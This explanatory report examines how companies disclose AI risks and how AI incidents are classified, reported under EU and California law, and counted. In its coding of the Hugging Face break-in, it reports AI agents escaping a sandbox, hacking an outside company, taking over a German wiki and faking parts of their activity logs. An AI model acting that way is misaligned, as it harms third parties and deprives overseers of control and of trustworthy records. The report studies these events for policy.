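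Companies rarely seem to base their risk disclosures on their own incidents. The share of companies that warned of any harm from AI rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6 percent of new warnings followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. When a company had already disclosed the risk, it usually left the text unchanged after an incident or revised it only in general terms. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

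The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident and passage, with a quotation to support each label, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated part of the work. A person then checked 100 incidents and 100 passages. Agreement with Opus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is strong agreement, but the samples checked by a person were small, and two models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

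The matching matters more to the result. It is loose in one way, because even a vague sentence counts as disclosure. Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing a case in which its Bing chatbot invented things. But the 24 types are narrow. When the researchers used seven broad categories instead, the undisclosed share of harms to society fell from 98 to 58 percent, because a warning about wrong answers from a chatbot then counted as a warning about harm to the news. The narrow types are closer to what a reader would want to know, but the 2 percent figure depends on using them.

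The sample also excludes private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76 percent of the matched incidents. The incident collections depend on press coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries. A missing warning also does not show that a company broke the law, since a harm can be serious for other people but too small to matter to the company's investors.

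### Risks to investors and risks to everyone else

The SEC's rule follows financial materiality, which requires a company to disclose what could affect its investors. Impact materiality requires a company to disclose the harm it could do to other people, whether or not the harm costs the company anything, and double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure.

Suppose a faulty system costs the public $50 million and the company $1 million in repairs and lost sales. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to warn its investors, but a company with $300 billion in revenue could reasonably not report the fault to its investors, even though the public lost just as much. Under impact materiality, both companies would report it.

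Supporters of financial materiality argue that serious harms come back to a company as fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so a rule for investors eventually captures them too. The rule also gives companies a fairly clear test and keeps filings focused on what their readers need. Supporters see protecting the public as a job for other laws. The study supports part of the argument, because warnings about discrimination and toxic content have become much more common, and people harmed in these ways can complain, sue or leave.

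But the argument fails for harms that the company cannot be made to pay for. A voter misled by a fake video rarely has a claim against the firm whose AI made it, and cannot easily show what they lost. Other laws do not always make up for this. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus on them. Anthropic does mention catastrophic harm to the public, but in a section on what could hurt an investment.

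Double materiality also has practical problems. Companies would have to estimate harms to society that researchers struggle to measure, and they might issue vague warnings instead. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that this happened with cybersecurity. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risk regardless of their exposure, and their warnings became less predictive of later breaches. European sustainability rules already require double materiality, but none of their ten topics specifically covers AI.

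Another option is to fine companies for harmful conduct, so that it becomes material to investors as well. Fines are probably the stronger remedy where a regulator can identify who did what. They work less well when many companies each contribute a little to the same harm.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes a smaller change. Companies would report material AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use to announce important events between regular reports. Readers would learn about actual incidents rather than possible ones. But companies would still only have to report incidents that should matter to investors, so Alphabet would probably not have had to report the Turkish outlets' losses.

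Mining offers some evidence that specific reports can change behaviour. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in their financial filings, even though the records were already public elsewhere. The records counted actual violations and accidents, which are harder to pad with general language than a list of possible risks. A similar rule for AI could require companies to publish the number and type of their incidents and roughly how many people each one affected.

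## How incidents are classified and counted

Requiring companies to publish the number and type of their AI incidents would help readers only if the companies agreed on what counts as one incident and how to classify it. Many AI incidents fit several categories, which makes them harder to classify than a mining injury such as a broken leg. Public collections also define incidents so differently that one has about twelve times as many entries as another.

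### Schemes for causes and schemes for harms

GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) is one of two widely used schemes for recording why an incident happened. Its three main fields are the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical fault that made it fail. Someone classifying a wrongful arrest might enter face recognition, a neural network and unbalanced training data. These labels help engineers find faults that recur in different products.

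MIT's causal taxonomy leaves out the technology. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines its three fields:

- entity: whether a decision or action by a person or by an AI system was responsible;
- intent: whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal;
- timing: whether it happened before or after deployment.

MIT's domain taxonomy mainly classifies harms. Researchers sorted more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. Some of the labels describe causes instead, so a pensioner's loss of savings would go under "malicious actors" if a scammer used a cloned voice, but under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" if an investment program was faulty. MIT built the scheme to organise risks that might occur. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between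 such schemes and records of actual events among the field's open problems.

A scheme from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University would put both cases under financial loss. Coders first decide whether AI caused any harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four requirements: an AI system, someone or something that suffered, a harm, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Among the incidents CSET has labelled, this test cuts the number in arts and entertainment from 35 to 19 and the number in transport from 28 to 21, which leaves transport with more incidents than entertainment.

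The AI Incident Database hosts all four schemes because people can reasonably classify the same incident in different ways. According to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the schemes covers the whole database.

### Which incidents companies must report by law

The narrower definitions in reporting laws also differ from one another. The table compares the EU AI Act's "serious incident" with the "critical safety incident" in SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models.

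| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Harm to people | Death or serious harm to health | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; any harm from a catastrophic risk |
| Other harm | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Only as part of a catastrophe |
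| Events without harm | Not covered | A model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

California treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

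The EU definition is broader in most respects. A hiring tool that illegally rejects women could cause a serious incident under the Act, because the fundamental rights category has no minimum number of victims, but it would be far below California's threshold. California's law can, however, cover a dangerous deception that a developer catches before it causes harm, which the Act's definition leaves out.

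Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also agree to submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports they receive, and that neither the EU's law nor California's requires public disclosure.

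### Coding the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of these schemes because its facts are unusually well documented, yet people classifying it could still disagree about almost every field.

| Scheme and field | A likely label | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal: entity | AI, because the agents chose to break in | Human, because OpenAI set the task and reduced the safeguards |
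| MIT causal: intent | Unintentional, because OpenAI did not expect it | Intentional, because the agents broke in to pursue a goal |
| MIT causal: timing | Before deployment, because the main model was never released | After deployment, if a company's internal use counts |
| MIT domain | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Multi-agent risks, because the agents shared what they learned |
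| GMF: technical failure | Training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, marked "known" because OpenAI accepted this | The same, marked "potential" by a coder who wants proof that it caused this break-in |
| CSET: type of harm | Intangible, for access to private data | Tangible, for the cost of repairs |

Intent is the hardest field to code because MIT's definition refers to an outcome of "pursuing a goal" without specifying whose goal. Each of the three causal fields has two reasonable answers, so coders could label the incident in eight different ways.

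The OECD's monitor, which finds and labels news stories automatically, has classified what seems to be the same break-in once as an incident and once as a hazard. In July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classified it as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. This stretches the term, since Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and harm to property would have been a safer choice. In August, OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) linked the break-in to a new mode of OpenAI's programming tool. Its summary describes disruption at Hugging Face, but the monitor labelled the event a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The other main collection, the AI Incident Database, has human editors, who grouped 12 reports on the break-in under a single entry, *Incident 1604* (2026).

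California did not require a report. An official from the governor's emergency services office told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth applies only if all of these are true:

- the model used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring;
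- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour;
- it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the first two were arguable and the third was the hardest to satisfy. The case for the first has since grown stronger. Mission Local reports that METR, one of the organisations that examined the events, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. On the second, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the test as excluded from the law, but the exclusion probably does not apply because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI.

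The third condition is a matter of judgement. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited. The official's conclusion is reasonable, though another official could have reached the opposite one. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company has to settle these questions before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help the government settle them. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

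The EU rules may not apply either. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* cites the AI Act's research exemption as one reason. Another is that the duty to report begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI did report another event, in which its agents took over a German wiki, but it is unclear under which rule.

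### How often coders agree

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two people with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of incidents to which both gave the same label. It can be misleading, because coders who use one label for most incidents will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

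kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label eight incidents minor and two severe, and they agree on eight of the ten. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, on average. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

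For labels with a natural order, such as levels of severity, MIT used weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. If two coders rate an incident 2 and 3, the penalty is 1. If they rate it 1 and 4, the penalty is 9. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

Suppose the coders give identical ratings to six incidents, differ by one step on three, and differ by three steps on the last. The squared differences add up to 12, an average of 1.2. If chance would produce an average of 2, weighted kappa is 1 − 1.2/2, or 0.4. If the coders had differed by only one step on the last of these ten incidents, the average would have been 0.4 and kappa would have doubled to 0.8, assuming the same chance figure.

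MIT's two coders reached a weighted kappa of 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, which are "fair" and "moderate" agreement on a common scale. The coders rated ten kinds of harm for each of ten incidents, so the severity figure uses 100 pairs of ratings, while the EU figure uses only ten. A coder who considers an incident more serious will probably rate it higher for several kinds of harm, so the 100 pairs contain less information than pairs from 100 separate incidents would.

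With a sample this small, two coders who agree on 7 of 10 incidents could plausibly have a long-run agreement rate anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. The pilot is good evidence that informed people can disagree a lot about severity, but it does not establish that they agree more about EU risk levels. MIT also chose at least one incident from each of its seven domains, so the sample was not typical of the database.

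MIT also compared eight language models with the labels the two coders settled on after discussion. With the original instructions, four of the models did worse than chance on EU risk levels. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two coders on all five sets of labels. This is encouraging, because people cannot classify thousands of incidents by hand. But MIT tested the model on the same ten incidents it had used to improve the instructions, and a kappa of 0.31 is a low standard to match. MIT plans a larger study, with some incidents set aside for testing.

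In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They measured agreement between coders on a random 150 of them using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, both below the usual minimum of 0.80 for firm conclusions. The coders had particular trouble separating malicious use from improper use, a distinction that matters for any claim about how much AI harm is deliberate.

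### The latest counts

| Source | Number of entries | What an entry is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably over 1,600 | An alleged harm or near harm, with the reports on it grouped together |
| OECD monitor | About 19,533 in early December 2026 | An incident or hazard that software found in the news |
| MIT tracker | About 1,200 in an earlier release | An incident from the AI Incident Database, labelled by a language model |

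The first figure is an estimate based on the Hugging Face incident's number in the database, 1604. The third is calculated from MIT's statement that 426 incidents made up 35 percent of the total.

The OECD figure comes from the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 600 fewer entries three weeks earlier. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD's supplier processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Recent entries include scams in which people lost money, a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. The monitor labels the last two as hazards. The total therefore counts worrying news stories, many of which involve no victims yet.

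OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these stories into 14 themes. The share of coverage has grown for some themes, risen and fallen for others, and declined for the rest. A theme's share can decline even when the number of stories about it grows. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 stories one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share halves although its story count rises by half.

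An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share of all AI-related events is stable. The monitor's website now says incidents are a declining share of AI news. Neither figure shows whether AI is becoming safer, because more stories about new products or investments would lower the share without preventing any harm.

MIT's tracker gives the most detailed breakdown by category. In the earlier release, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35 percent of all incidents, and 57 percent of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in this domain, 329 (77 percent) belong to the subdomain "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". This is broader than it sounds, since MIT's definition also covers humiliating or sexual images and plagiarism by students. (MIT's pages number the subdomain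 differently, so its name is the safer reference.)

The jump to 57 percent probably reflects some real growth in misuse, because convincing fakes have become cheap to make. But the database captures only a tiny part of the problem, as the FBI's 22,000 AI-related complaints for 2025 show. Because it records so few cases, a modest change in which scams journalists cover could noticeably change its figures.

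A change in labelling can also look like a change in the kinds of incidents that occur. The earlier release put 35 percent of incidents in the EU's high-risk category, or about 425 of roughly 1,200. A later release from the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the share at 26 percent. If that release covered about 1,600 incidents, around 415 were high-risk, slightly fewer than before. Adding new incidents could not have lowered the count, so MIT most likely relabelled old ones, as it had announced in June that it would.

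### Why the counts rise and fall

Mengesha and colleagues identify three factors that determine how many incidents a database records. As a formula:

Recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose use of a system doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of harms recorded doubles because journalists take more interest. The number of recorded harms triples (2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3) even though each use is now safer.

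The researchers tried to separate these factors for chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users, but neither the OECD monitor nor the AI Incident Database gave a usable trend. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to at least 10,014, almost entirely because of two broad reports, one of which was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

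The researchers therefore made their own estimate from surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI. Conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those with a harmful or inadequate response rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60 to 33 percent.

These figures are rough because they depend on other companies' chatbots behaving like ChatGPT, and because the rate of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on especially challenging conversations, which probably exaggerates it. The researchers concluded, with 59 percent probability, that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. Their estimate is still more informative than the rise from 8 entries to 77, which mostly reflected repetition.

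News coverage can distort incident counts in both directions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI leads to more reports, while failures that become routine stop being news, and the second effect is probably much larger. Companies' own figures can also mislead, because a company that invests more in detecting abuse finds more of it and can look worse than a careless one.

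News-based collections also favour dramatic events reported in English. A round-up by the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that many scams exploit victims' familiarity with local people or institutions. A fake video of a regional television doctor, for example, may ruin dozens of pensioners financially without any English-language newspaper mentioning it.

Databases also need a rule for repeated harm. The AI Incident Database groups similar events with the same causes, harms and system as "variants" of the first one. This prevents a single fault from dominating the statistics, but it gives very different events equal weight. Robodebt, which led to repayments to about 381,000 people, could count as one incident, the same as a voice-cloning scam with one victim. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in the field when to count repeated or widespread harm as separate incidents.

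Slow and private harms are the most likely to be missing from incident collections. In Jiao and colleagues' collection, the most common specific harm to children was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use and none for desensitisation. They warn against treating these counts as a ranking of what actually happens to children. The fake nudes in Almendralejo left a record in images, a court case and newspaper stories, but a child who gradually gives up friends for a chatbot may leave none. About 86 percent of the collection came from the OECD monitor, so it shares that source's dependence on the news.

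The coding adds to the problem because each incident received only one label for harm to an individual child. The study therefore records Sewell Setzer's death as loss of life, and his months of dependence on the chatbot appear only under the type of failure.

Companies can also keep incidents secret. Only 2 percent of the incidents in MIT's tracker happened before deployment, but outsiders rarely see what goes wrong in a laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in became public because an outside victim noticed it and OpenAI then came forward. KQED points out that nobody can tell how often similar incidents have happened at companies that stayed silent.

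Misuse is especially hard to track over time because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyber-attacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether harm per attempt was rising or falling.

### Ranking by number or by severity

Even a complete count would be a poor guide to which category does the most damage. Suppose a country recorded every AI incident in a year and what each one cost:

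| Category | Incidents | Average loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million |
| Faulty decisions on benefits | 30 | $2 million | $60 million |
| Failures of widely used systems | 3 | $300 million | $900 million |

Scams make up 90 percent of the incidents but less than 1 percent of the losses, and ranking by loss reverses the order. The ranking by loss is also less reliable, because missing one of the three large failures would lower the total by $300 million, while missing 100 scams would lower it by $2 million. Three large failures in a year are also too few to predict the number in the next year, which might be zero or six.

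Money is a poor measure of many harms, such as a wrongful arrest or a sexual deepfake. MIT's tracker instead rates severity in steps for ten kinds of harm. Its users can count the incidents above a chosen level, but they cannot meaningfully add the ratings, because two incidents rated 2 are not necessarily as bad as one rated 4. The ratings also depend on judgements of severity, and agreement between MIT's two coders on these was low (kappa 0.31).

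Answering narrow questions about AI harms is easier than ranking all of them. Mengesha and colleagues propose specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For example, a city that uses AI to assess benefit claims could ask how many of the people assessed this way receive a wrong decision each year. It could estimate the number by rechecking a random sample of their claims, including those that nobody had complained about.
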